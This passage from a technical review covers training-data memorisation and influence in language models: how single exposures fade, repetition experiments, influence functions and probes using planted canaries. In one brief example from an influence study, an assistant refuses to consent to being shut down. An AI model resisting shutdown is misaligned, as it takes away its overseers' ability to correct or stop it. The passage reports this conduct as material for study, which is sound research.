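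The checkpoint at step 249 shows that there had been an effect, but someone with only the final models would have found none from either passage and might have concluded that there never was one. Some effect may also have remained in the final models. The experiment would probably have missed an effect half the size of the pianist's minimum, which would still have made the passage 11 times more probable.

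The unaltered run would have been a misleading control because, at the final step, one group of altered models differed from it by 0.0522 nats on a passage they had never seen. The difference appeared in all eight seeds, and Speck and Shepard attribute it to drift shared by all the altered runs.

Replacing the row changed the final parameters. The distance between an altered model and its unaltered twin grew throughout the first half of training and ended at 44% of the distance between models with different seeds. But random characters moved the parameters about as far as prose did, so almost any training text changes the final model in a literal sense. Influence depends on whether the change is related to the text's content, which the distance between parameters doesn't measure.

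These results come from one pair of passages, one small model and one point in training, and Speck and Shepard did not preregister the passage measurements. They also chose a point when the learning rate was at its peak and 98% of training was still to come, so the Pythia results would predict a lot of forgetting.

### How fast a single exposure fades

Some of the fading is mechanical. Most developers use weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) proposes that a model forgets an example at least as fast as this shrinkage accumulates. The fraction of an update from step t₁ that survives weight decay until step t₂ is:

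w = Π (1 − learning rate at step s × decay coefficient), for all steps s from t₁ to t₂

With Speck and Shepard's settings, about 73% of an update from step 200 would remain at the end of training. Their estimate for the pianist passage fell to about a quarter of its early value. If that estimate is roughly right, most of the decline came from training on other text.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, found that models forget facts according to a power law in the number of training steps. An effect that follows such a law fades quickly at first and then more slowly, so checkpoints thousands of steps apart can miss most of the decline. They also found that models forgot faster when their training data contained duplicates, and more slowly when they trained with larger batches.

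Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, measured how well larger models recall a text soon after a single exposure. They continued training from a Pythia checkpoint, put a new text into the first batch, and tested every ten steps how much of it the model could write. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimiser carries part of each update over into the following steps. With 128 sequences per batch, the 6.9-billion-parameter model reproduced only about 12 tokens in a row even at the peak, and about 5 when the text's tokens were in random order. Recall of the ordinary texts fell as batches grew, and Pythia's original batches had 1,024 sequences, so a model of this size is very unlikely to recite an arbitrary text it was trained on only once.

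In a further experiment with repeated texts, Huang and colleagues found that later checkpoints learned to recite longer stretches than earlier ones. This is compatible with the weaker immediate effects that Lesci and colleagues measured late in training, because a better model already predicts much of the text and so needs a smaller gain to recite it. Gain and recitation also differed for the shuffled texts, which the model usually recited less of than the originals, even though its predictions of them improved faster.

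### Repetition, corpus size and timing

Researchers can use the *Hubble* models to study repetition in longer runs. The developers planted book passages, biographies, chats and test questions in the training data of the "perturbed" models, and randomly assigned each text to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times (smaller collections used fewer levels). They first removed 7,540 documents that overlapped with the planted texts, so that these counts would be accurate. The planted copies made up 0.08% of the 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token one.

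Random assignment provides a control within each model, because texts with 0 copies differ from the others only by chance. This control is sometimes better than the matching standard model. For example, the perturbed models predicted even the unplanted biographies better than the standard models did, because they had learned the template from the planted ones. Comparing planted with unplanted biographies in the same model removes the effect of learning the template.

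One simple measure is the chance that a randomly chosen planted text has a lower loss than a randomly chosen unplanted one, where 0.5 means no difference. For passages from little-read books and models trained on 500 billion tokens, the results were:

| Copies | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.539 |
| 4 | 0.504 | 0.556 |
| 16 | 0.552 | 0.732 |
| 64 | 0.730 | 0.996 |
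| 256 | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The standard 8-billion-parameter model, which had not trained on any of these passages, scored between 0.486 and 0.545 on the same comparisons, so a single copy had no effect distinguishable from chance. At 16 copies, the effect was clear in the larger model but doubtful in the smaller one.

The effect of repeating a text depends on the size of the corpus. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less on nearly all tasks than those trained on 100 billion. In the smaller corpus, even one copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the test sets. Copies are further apart in a larger corpus. If 256 copies are spread evenly, they come about 190 steps apart in the shorter run and 930 in the longer one. Weight decay also has more time to shrink early updates. An update from the start of the shorter run would keep a little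 over a third of its size by the end, compared with about half a percent in the longer run. The comparison shows that diluting the copies in a larger corpus reduces memorisation, but not how much spacing and weight decay each contribute.

To test the effect of timing, the developers trained six more models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, inserting the texts during only one half or one quarter of training. The evaluations found no memorisation in the final model when the texts appeared only in the first quarter, but more memorisation when they appeared only in the last quarter than when they were spread throughout training. In checkpoints from the four single-quarter experiments, memorisation of texts with 256 copies rose while the copies were being inserted, peaked when insertion stopped, and then declined.

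The *Hubble* developers recommend placing sensitive data early in training, and Lesci and colleagues reached the same conclusion from studying Pythia. This is sensible advice when such data has to be used. But the *Hubble* developers describe their tests as lower bounds on what a model has memorised, and the result depends on the test. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on it, while exact recitation only began to differ at 16 copies.

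### Sequences that seem to come back

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Memories*, report what looks like the opposite of forgetting. They followed sequences through training steps 10,000 to 20,000 of Pythia's 1-billion-parameter model and through a similar stretch of Amber-7B, another open model. At each checkpoint they gave the model 32 tokens of a sequence and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the model's next 64 tokens into the true continuation. To study single exposures, they excluded sequences if they found a run of 30 or more of the same tokens elsewhere in the training data from that period.

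The model never came close to reproducing the vast majority of sequences. For the others, the number of edits separating the model's output from the original text rose and fell between checkpoints with no overall trend. Some sequences were more than 50 edits away at step 10,000 and fewer than 10 away at a later checkpoint, although the model had apparently not been trained on them again.

Duan and colleagues then added a little random noise to the parameters of the model from step 10,000. They did this 200 times for each sequence and kept the output closest to the true text. The noise brought back many of the sequences that later reappeared in training, but not those that never reappeared or those the model had not yet been trained on. The recoverable sequences, which they call latent memories, had much lower losses than the others while the model was still writing them incorrectly.

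The low losses largely explain the reappearance. When a wrong token is only slightly more probable than the correct one, a tiny change in the parameters can reverse their order. Everything after that token may then change too, so the output can go from dozens of errors to almost none while the loss hardly changes. The output can also change without further training. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, could not reproduce between 10% and 20% of the Pythia sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised, and they suspect that small numerical differences in hardware and software are the cause.

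So a sequence can disappear from a model's output while remaining in its parameters. The decline in the *Hubble* timing experiments was different, because the probability of the planted Wikipedia passages itself fell once the copies stopped. Speck and Shepard also measured probabilities, so a chance deviation in the generated text cannot explain their result either.

The studies also covered different texts. Lesci and colleagues averaged over whole batches, while Duan and colleagues selected the few sequences that a model nearly reproduced at some point. If one text in a thousand kept an advantage of 1 nat per token and the rest kept none, the average would be 0.001 nats, which neither Lesci and colleagues nor Speck and Shepard would have a realistic chance of detecting.

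There is some evidence that texts differ in this way. Eichin and colleagues compared sequences that Pythia had memorised after more than five occurrences with ones it memorised after five or fewer. In simulated updates, training on other data tended to undo what the model had learned about the first group, but had little effect on the second. This could help explain why models forget texts with many copies once the copies stop appearing, but retain some rare ones. However, the second group included only sequences that the final model could still recite, so the result does not show that models generally retain rare texts.

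The studies disagree about whether a single exposure created the lasting memories. Duan and colleagues believe it did, but they had no model trained without the sequences for comparison. The three examples they print are a Creative Commons licence notice, an automated help message from a chat about the Ubuntu operating system, and a website disclaimer. All three kinds of text exist in many slightly different versions, and a search for 30 identical tokens in one stretch of training would miss many of them.

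Huang and colleagues examined the rarest sequences that Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite and sorted them all into four groups. Templates whose variable details were already in the prompt made up 54%, variants of other texts 21%, predictable patterns such as number series 17%, and combinations of common phrases 8%. A checkpoint could already write some of these sequences before training reached them. The model that Bordt and Pawelczyk retrained without any exact copies could likewise still complete a significant fraction of the removed sequences.

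The comparison with control sequences that the model had not yet been trained on is inconclusive, because Duan and colleagues selected the two sets differently. They chose latent sequences that a later checkpoint nearly reproduced. A fair control would use unseen sequences that a later checkpoint also nearly reproduced before training on them, and noise might well recover those too. Until someone runs that comparison, the latent memories are strong evidence that a model can retain a text even when its output is wrong, but weak evidence that one exposure was enough to store it.

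## Estimating influence from gradients

Researchers who cannot retrain a model can estimate a text's influence from the finished model. An influence function is a formula that estimates how a model's parameters, and therefore its predictions, would change if one training text counted slightly less. Statisticians have used influence functions since the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017.

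### From removing a text to a formula

The gradient of a text's loss lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. Training moves the parameters against the gradient, which lowers the loss. If training continued until the average loss over all N training texts could fall no further, the gradients of the texts would sum to zero.

Removing a text x upsets this balance, so the lowest point of the average loss moves to parameters that predict x slightly worse. How far it moves depends on the curvature of the average loss. The Hessian is a table of this curvature, listing how quickly each entry of the gradient changes as each parameter changes. The lowest point barely shifts where the curvature is strong, because even a small move makes the other texts much harder to predict, but it can move a long way where the average loss is nearly flat.

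The inverse of the Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the missing gradient into a movement of the parameters. Removing x moves them by about H⁻¹∇L(x)/N, where ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss on x. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on an output x′ gives the estimated change in that loss:

I(x ⇒ x′) ≈ (1/N) ∇L(x′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x)

As in the retraining definition, a positive value means that x helped the model predict x′. Here, L is usually the loss summed over tokens rather than averaged. Many papers leave out the factor 1/N, which doesn't affect the ranking of training texts.

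Suppose that a model has two parameters and 1,000 training texts. The average loss has a curvature of 4 in the first parameter and 0.25 in the second, and the parameters do not interact. H⁻¹ then multiplies the first entry of a gradient by 0.25 and the second by 4. The gradient of the loss on the output is (1, 1). With these invented numbers, two training texts compare as follows:

| Training text | Gradient | Gradient after H⁻¹ | Score with H⁻¹ | Score without H⁻¹ |
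|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | (0.5, 4) | 4.5 | 3 |
| B | (4, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 | 4 |

Removing A would raise the loss on the output by about 4.5/1,000, or 0.0045 nats, and removing B would raise it by 0.001 nats. B's gradient is large only in the first parameter, which the other training texts hold almost fixed. Without the Hessian, which accounts for this, B would seem more influential than A.

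### Three approximations of the Hessian

A small GPT-2 model has about 125 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 16 quadrillion entries. That matrix is too large to store, let alone invert. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared three ways around this problem.

Gradient similarity leaves out the curvature and compares the two gradients directly, as in the last column of the example. It needs far less compute than the other two methods.

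K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) keeps the curvature but assumes that layers do not interact. Within each layer, it also assumes that the inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at the outputs. Two smaller tables, one for the inputs and one for those gradients, can then replace the layer's full curvature table. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, this reduces 5.6 trillion entries to about 10 million.

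TrackStar first compresses each gradient with a random projection, which approximately preserves the similarities between gradients. It then estimates the curvature from how the compressed gradients vary across training texts and queries, where a query is an output whose sources someone wants to find. Including the queries reduces the weight of directions they all share, such as those that come from a common question template.

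In their comparison, Sindlinger and colleagues compressed the gradients for all three methods and scaled them to the same length. Scaling stops texts with unusually large gradients from dominating every ranking. However, the resulting score is a similarity between −1 and 1 and no longer an estimate in nats. In the two-parameter example, A would score 0.98 and B 0.24.

Even when the Hessian takes little compute, estimating influence still requires a gradient for every training text that might be a source. TrackStar computes and compresses these gradients once, then reuses them for all later queries. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* to search the entire pretraining corpus of an 8-billion-parameter model, which has 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens.

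They also found that testing a method on few candidates can make it look much better than it is. When TRAK, an earlier gradient method, had to find sentences stating a fact among about 300 distractors, it scored 0.401, where 1 means that a correct sentence always ranks first. Among 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001.

Chang and colleagues tested influence more directly by training the finished model for one more step on a retrieved text and measuring the change in the probability of the correct answer. The texts that TrackStar found raised this probability more than those from a keyword search did, although the keyword search was better at finding texts that stated the fact. The test measures the effect of one more exposure to a text, which may differ from the effect the text had when the model first trained on it.

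### Why the scores do not match retraining

The formula assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the average loss and that this point is unique. Neither is true of a large neural network. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so researchers replace it with a similar matrix G that never has negative curvature, and add a small constant λ, called damping, to its diagonal. The score becomes ∇L(x′)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(x), where I is the identity matrix.

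Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, tested whether such scores predict the effect of leaving out one training example. For logistic regression, a simple model that satisfies the assumptions, they did. For neural networks they mostly failed. The table gives correlations between the scores and three other ways of calculating the effect of removal on test loss, for networks that classify handwritten digits:

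| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished model | Constrained update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

The retraining experiments removed only 20 examples per network, one at a time, so chance alone could produce correlations of up to about 0.44 in either direction. The results are therefore too noisy to rank the networks, but they don't show the strong agreement that an accurate estimate would produce.

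The last column contains their reply to the objection. Starting from the finished parameters θₛ, they looked for new parameters θ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θₛ) − εL(x, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖²

Here Dᵢ penalises changes in the model's predictions on training example i, −εL(x, θ) rewards a higher loss on x, and the λ term penalises large changes to the parameters. Bae and colleagues call the solution the proximal Bregman response function. It describes the result of making the finished model slightly worse at x while changing everything else as little as possible.

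Bae and colleagues traced the mismatch with retraining to five causes. Three are differences between this constrained update and retraining, which starts from different parameters, has no penalty for moving far from the trained model, and continues to improve a model that had not finished learning. The other two are errors from treating the update as linear and from solving the equations approximately. In every task, including one with a small language model, the three differences accounted for most of the mismatch.

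The reply defends the calculation convincingly, and later work has adopted it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents the constrained update as an answer to the original formula's poor performance. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates of group influence against the constrained update instead of retraining. However, the reply also means that a high score is evidence only that the finished model's prediction is sensitive to x. This is useful for finding mislabelled examples or likely sources, but it does not establish that a model trained without x would have predicted anything different.

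Some of the mismatch may come from random differences between training runs, and averaging over many retrained models would reduce that part. The calculation is also less accurate for groups of texts. When Bae and colleagues removed a larger share of the training data, the error from treating the update as linear rose sharply, so adding up the scores of many near-duplicates may not give their joint effect.

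### Searching for the sources of an assistant's answers

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply influence functions to language models at large scale, in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*. They studied four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, while the largest networks in earlier influence studies had about 300 million. They used EK-FAC, a version of K-FAC with more accurate curvature values. On small networks and the 810-million-parameter model, its estimates correlated better with the constrained update than plain gradient similarity did.

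Many of their queries were answers from a conversational assistant. For most of the analyses, they scanned at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each and reused the training gradients across many queries. They also tried scanning only the 10,000 sequences with the most relevant word overlap for each query, which takes less computation but misses sources that share few words with the answer.

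Influence was very uneven across training sequences. Among the most influential 0.01% of sequences, the scores for most queries followed a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of total positive influence, depending on the query.

Even so, no single sequence accounted for an answer. In this study, an influence of 1 means that one more training copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole answer by 1 nat, making it about 2.7 times as probable. In the eight queries whose influence distributions Grosse and colleagues plotted, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. The answers contained far more than 1 nat of information, so the researchers concluded that the model had learned to produce them from many sequences.

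In the larger models, the most influential sequences often shared an answer's theme but not its wording. In one query, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences all shared short strings of tokens with the answer, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the computer Hal asks why the crew cannot stay.

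Grosse and colleagues checked many assistant answers for copying, mainly using the sequences selected by word overlap. They found no clear case of the assistant copying a whole sentence or the flow of ideas in a paragraph, apart from famous quotations and answers to prompts designed to elicit memorised text.

A test of whether the method could detect copying used six famous passages as queries, and the top results contained the passage in every case. For the opening sentence of *Anna Karenina*, the most influential sequence was a book review that quoted it in full, but its influence was only 0.009, which corresponds to making the quotation 0.9% more probable. For a passage from the Gettysburg Address, the highest influence was 0.452.

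If the model already predicts the Tolstoy quotation almost perfectly, another copy would barely improve the prediction. This would explain the quotation's low score, and it would make low scores weak evidence against memorisation. The top results for ordinary answers did not contain the answers' wording, whereas those for famous passages did, which is better evidence that the ordinary answers were not memorised.

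Grosse and colleagues' results are good evidence that typical answers were not copies of widely repeated text, but they leave open whether the assistant sometimes copied rare text. Famous passages appear many times in a large corpus, so a scan of a fraction of it will almost certainly include some copies, but it could easily miss a text that appears only once. Grosse and colleagues also computed influence only for the base models, while the assistant was larger than any of them and had been trained further.

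### Testing the rankings on filtered training data

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether high-scoring texts contain what the model needed to learn. They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens from Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text. They then removed every sentence they found that had a particular property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained a second model on the rest.

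Each grammatical test compared a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A test was usable if the full model gave the correct sentence the higher probability and the filtered model did not. For each usable test, a sample of 5 million training sentences was ranked by how much more each one favoured the correct sentence than the incorrect one. Precision is the share of the top ten sentences that had the target property.

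For the models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, the results were:

| Construction | Usable tests | Correct only in the filtered model | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexives ("himself") | 354 of 1,000 | 103 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negation or question | 33 of 100 | 1 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "There are few cars" | 69 of 1,000 | 1 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
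| "Which girls ran?" | 191 of 1,000 | 49 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

K-FAC was the most precise method for all four constructions. Accounting for curvature did not always help, since TrackStar did much worse than gradient similarity on the questions. A keyword search perfectly identified sentences with reflexives and matched K-FAC on the questions.

The tests on facts, such as which country Warsaw is the capital of, used the largest Common Corpus model and another trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The best precision was 35% for the Common Corpus model and 26% for the Wikipedia model, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. This is far better than chance, because the sentences removed for all the facts together made up only 0.6% of the Common Corpus data and 1.2% of Wikipedia. But most of the top ten results still did not mention both halves of the fact.

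Many of the other sentences were loosely relevant. "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to prefer "himself" after "the boy". In the Wikipedia model, 66% of K-FAC's top ten results for a fact mentioned only one of its two names, and 19% mentioned both. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." also ranked highly, which Sindlinger and colleagues attribute to scaling all gradients to the same length.

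The method is therefore not necessarily wrong when it ranks a sentence without the target property as influential. The retraining shows that the removed sentences mattered as a group, but not that the others had no effect. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a concurrent study, *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), that tested this on 15 grammatical constructions. Removing the most influential sentences that lacked the target construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number at random.

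The usable tests are also less reliable than they appear. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one random seed and shuffled the data separately for the full and filtered models. Some results may therefore have changed because of random differences between the runs rather than the missing target sentences. For reflexives, only the full model got 354 tests right, but only the filtered model got another 103 right. The counts were closer for facts, at 52 and 30 with Common Corpus and 261 and 158 with Wikipedia.

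Sindlinger and colleagues attribute some of the reversals to competition between answers, since a model trained on fewer sentences about Warsaw is less likely to wrongly choose it as the capital of the Czech Republic. Other reversals could be due to chance, as could a similar number of the usable facts. Repeating the experiment with several seeds would help separate real effects from chance. The filters add more uncertainty. In a hand-checked sample, the filter for questions such as "Which girls ran?" found 62% of the relevant sentences, and only 62% of the sentences it selected were relevant.

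A real search would usually also lack the incorrect sentence. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for facts and for two of the constructions, but much worse for reflexives and for words like "anymore".

### Influence without a chosen output

All these scores depend on which output someone chooses to explain. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, avoid that choice by measuring how far a training step moves the parameters towards their final values. If θ_t are the parameters before step t and θ_T the final ones, the contribution of that step's batch is:

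contribution = ‖θ_T − θ_t‖² − ‖θ_T − θ_{t+1}‖²

A positive value means the batch moved the model closer to its final state. The contributions over a whole run add up to the squared distance between the starting and final parameters. Nishida and colleagues divide a batch's contribution among its texts by assuming plain gradient descent and computing each text's gradient at the last saved checkpoint.

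The analysis covered 18 training runs of the Pythia models, with 154 checkpoints each. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the average contribution peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1% of texts moved the model away from its final state, but near the end 8% to 10% did. Literary texts were relatively prominent among the strongest contributors early in training, and scientific and technical texts were later. This shift appeared across model sizes and in most runs with other random seeds, with some differences in timing.

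The approximation is least accurate early in training, when the parameters change most between checkpoints. When Nishida and colleagues retrained parts of the 70-million-parameter run and saved every step, the approximate and exact contributions correlated at 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but at 0.95 after step 100,000. The estimates showing the early prominence of literature are therefore less accurate than those showing the later rise of science. The approximation also assumes plain gradient descent, although the models used a more complex optimiser, and this check did not test the effect of that simplification.

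The shift from literature to science also depends on measuring distance between parameters. It did not consistently appear when Nishida and colleagues instead scored texts by how well their gradients matched those of held-out text from a single domain, and the results varied with the domain. A large movement of the parameters need not reflect a text's content, as with Speck and Shepard's random characters.

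## Designing probes of what the model predicts and writes

A behavioural probe gives a model some text and scores what the model predicts or writes next. It requires neither gradients nor retraining. If it scores only written output, it even works on a commercial chatbot whose parameters and probabilities are secret, where probes of internal activations are impossible. Anyone who builds a behavioural probe has to make six choices:

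| Choice | Common options |
|---|---|
| Target text | A natural passage, or a canary (an artificial text planted in the training data) |
| Prompt | The words before the target, from the document's start or from a later point |
| Scored tokens | A fixed number from the start of the target, or only the critical words |
| Output | Probabilities, greedy decoding or repeated samples |
| Baseline | The same model before training on the text, or a model trained without it |
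| Decoys | Similar texts that were never in the training data |

### Three scores for the same secret

Window loss is the average loss over a fixed number of tokens at the start of the target. Span loss is the average over only the tokens that matter, such as the digits of a phone number. Exact recall is the share of targets that the model writes out correctly. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (Fan, Zhuang and Li, 2026) compared all three measures and found that they sometimes disagreed.

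Researchers planted 20 text canaries and 20 image canaries in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that accepts images and text. Each canary contained a secret code of 16 hexadecimal characters. For the text canaries, the prompt asked for the diagnostic label of a numbered sample, and the answer contained the code. Once the model could recite every code, they fine-tuned the model on other data without canaries and measured what changed. In another version, they stopped training on the image canaries before the model could recite any of them.

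The table shows the three disagreements, with changes in loss in nats per token. A positive change means the model predicts the text less well.

| Canaries | Further training data | Window loss (20 tokens) | Secret loss (13 tokens) | Exact recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Finding buttons in screenshots | +0.0001 | +0.0133 | 1.00 → 0.88 |
| Text | Refusals of harmful requests | +0.0150 | +0.0004 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
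| Image, partly learned | Finding buttons in screenshots | −0.0070 | +0.0076 | 0 → 0 |

The screenshot training damaged some text canaries, but the window loss hardly moved. The positions of the tokens explain why. The window covers positions 0 to 19:

| Part of the answer | Positions | Inside the window |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory words | 0–9 | All 10 |
| Marker before the code | 10 | Yes |
| Secret code | 11–23 | 9 of 13 |
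| Marker after the code | 24 | No |

Loss stayed almost unchanged up to position 22. At position 23, the last token of the secret, it rose to about 450 times its earlier value. Greedy recall failed in seven of 60 attempts (20 canaries in each of three training runs), always in the last one or two characters. For example, one code that ended in "0bba" came out as "0b68". The secret loss includes this damage, but averaging over 13 tokens and 20 canaries makes it look tiny. For the worst canary, the loss on the whole code rose by 1.6 nats, which makes the correct code about a fifth as probable.

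Exact recall overstated the damage. When Fan and colleagues added 15 random samples to each greedy attempt, the correct code appeared in 58 of the 60 cases, so the model still had nearly all the codes.

After training on refusals, the window loss rose although the secrets were intact. Loss on the ten introductory tokens rose by 0.0297 nats each, which added 10 × 0.0297 / 20, or 0.0149, to the window average. The nine secret tokens in the window added 0.0002. About 99% of the rise therefore came from text that was not secret, and someone with only the window score might have reported that the model was forgetting the codes. Most of the rise disappeared when Fan and colleagues merged the fine-tuning update into the model's main parameters instead of loading it separately.

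The result for the partly learned image canaries is ambiguous. The lower window loss suggests the model was getting better at predicting the codes, but the later tokens of the secret became harder to predict, and recall stayed at zero. The model may have learned something about these particular codes, or only become better at predicting that hexadecimal characters come next.

Decoys, which are strings in the same format with different codes, could separate these explanations. If the loss fell as much on the decoys as on the true code, the model would have learned the format rather than the code. Fan and colleagues did not test decoys in this condition, but they did test them on two smaller models under other conditions, where the loss was 2.3 to 10.9 nats per token lower on the true code than on the decoys. One of these models, Llama-3.2-1B, recited none of the codes, although further training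 had barely changed its loss on them. Its loss on the introductory words had risen sharply, so greedy decoding presumably went wrong before it reached the code. Exact recall can therefore also fail because the model mispredicts text that is not secret.

The evidence is limited to 20 canaries of each kind, three runs per condition and one main model. Fan and colleagues selected the three cases after seeing the results. Recall fell in only one of the 26 conditions with fully learned canaries, and across all 34 conditions the changes in window loss and secret loss correlated at 0.82. The three cases did not recur in the smaller models. The study therefore provides little evidence of how often such scores disagree. But the first two failures follow from arithmetic and could occur in any model, since a window that ends at position 19 does not capture a change at position 23.

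### Greedy or sampled output

Greedy decoding can miss a text that the model is quite likely to write. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example from Pythia's 12-billion-parameter model, with a prompt of 50 tokens and a target of 50. Greedy decoding reproduced the first 36 tokens of the target. The next correct token ranked second in probability, so greedy decoding chose another token and never returned to the text. The model would have ranked every later token first given the correct preceding tokens. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the whole target 16.2% of the time.

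If a single attempt succeeds with probability q, the number of attempts n needed to obtain the text at least once with probability p is:

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

If a model has probability q = 0.162 of producing the target text in one sample, it has a better than even chance of producing it at least once in four samples, and a 95% chance in 17. The experimenter can calculate q without generating any samples, by multiplying the probabilities of the target's tokens under the chosen sampling method. Hayes and colleagues checked this by generating 1,000 outputs for each of 250 texts, and the observed and calculated rates matched. Experimenters should report q as well as greedy recall when the token probabilities are available. Otherwise, they can only estimate q by repeated sampling.

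### Where the prompt starts

Many studies prompt a model with the beginning of a training document. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* shows how much the results can depend on that choice. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, 2% of which came from old books. Each book segment had 8,192 tokens, the most the models could process at once, and selected segments appeared between 1 and 128 times.

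Given only the first 50 tokens of a segment, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 without an error for 248 of the 500 segments it had trained on 128 times. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt began further into the segment. In one example from the smallest model, a 500-token prompt from the start of the segment produced an almost perfect continuation. A prompt of the same length produced only the first few words correctly when it began 128 tokens later, and scattered fragments when it began 2,048 tokens later.

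The effect of prompt length also depended on the distance from the start, called the offset. At offset zero, the two smaller models recalled less as the prompt grew longer. At later offsets, longer prompts improved recall, but never to its level at offset zero. A probe that tests only one offset could therefore suggest that longer prompts help or that they hurt, depending on the offset chosen.

Xu and colleagues suspected that the special token marking the start of a document might trigger the recall. They retrained the smallest model so that it could not use this token, but recall at offset zero hardly changed, so the opening words seem to be the cue.

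In another experiment, the researchers replaced the first 4,000 tokens of the repeated segments with excerpts from other books and tested recall of the remaining text. The table compares results for the largest model with and without this replacement. Overlap is the share of the true continuation that also appears, in the same order, in the model's greedy output. Unrelated texts score about 0.18. The losses are converted from the published perplexities.

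| Position of the repeated text in training | Copies | Overlap | Loss in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 1 | 0.185 | 2.78 |
| From the start | 128 | 0.965 | 0.01 |
| After 4,000 other tokens | 1 | 0.176 | 4.41 |
| After 4,000 other tokens | 128 | 0.181 | 1.29 |

For the displaced text, 128 copies lowered the loss by about 3.1 nats per token compared with one copy, while the overlap remained at the level of unrelated text. Xu and colleagues recommend moving sensitive text deeper into the training sequence to prevent recitation. Moving the text did prevent greedy recitation from these prompts, but the model clearly retained a great deal about it. They did not compare other decoding methods.

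The effect may be weaker in ordinary corpora, where copies of a passage can fall at different positions. Even so, a failed test at one offset is poor evidence that a model has not memorised a passage. A better probe tries several offsets and prompt lengths and keeps the best score. It must test the decoys the same way, because the best of several scores will usually be higher than a single score, even for text the model has not memorised.

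Text placed before the prompt also affects measured memorisation, mostly in borderline cases. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) tested 50,000 web passages on three models and counted a passage as extractable if the loss on its next 32 tokens was below 0.5 nats per token. Putting another document in front pushed some passages over this threshold and more of them back under it, but passages far from the threshold almost never switched. Formatting the prompt as a chat conversation substantially lowered measured memorisation in all three models. A base model's score and a chatbot's score are therefore comparable only if the prompts have the same format.

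### Choosing words that are hard to guess

A probe works best on words that a model could not predict unless it had trained on the text, such as "rained" after "Once upon a time it". Memorising the text can lower the loss on a word by at most 0.1 nats if the model would give it a probability of 0.9 anyway, but by up to 6.9 nats if the probability would be 0.001.

Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, built a probe on this principle for models that return only text. They use "surprisal" as another name for the loss on a word. Their procedure has four steps:

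1. A small reference model, BERT, estimates the surprisal of each word in the passage. The researchers keep up to ten words with a log-probability below −12. In another version, they keep words for which BERT considers more than 2,000 alternatives more probable.
2. Optionally, other small models try to guess the words, and the researchers discard any that these models get right.
3. They hide one word at a time and ask the target model to fill the gap.
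4. For fiction, they classify a passage as memorised if the model restores at least two words, since one could be a lucky guess.

A controlled test shows what the selection achieves. Ravichander and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions that was probably not in its training data, and compared how many hidden words the model restored before and afterwards:

| Selection method | Hidden words | Restored before | Restored after |
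|---|---|---|---|
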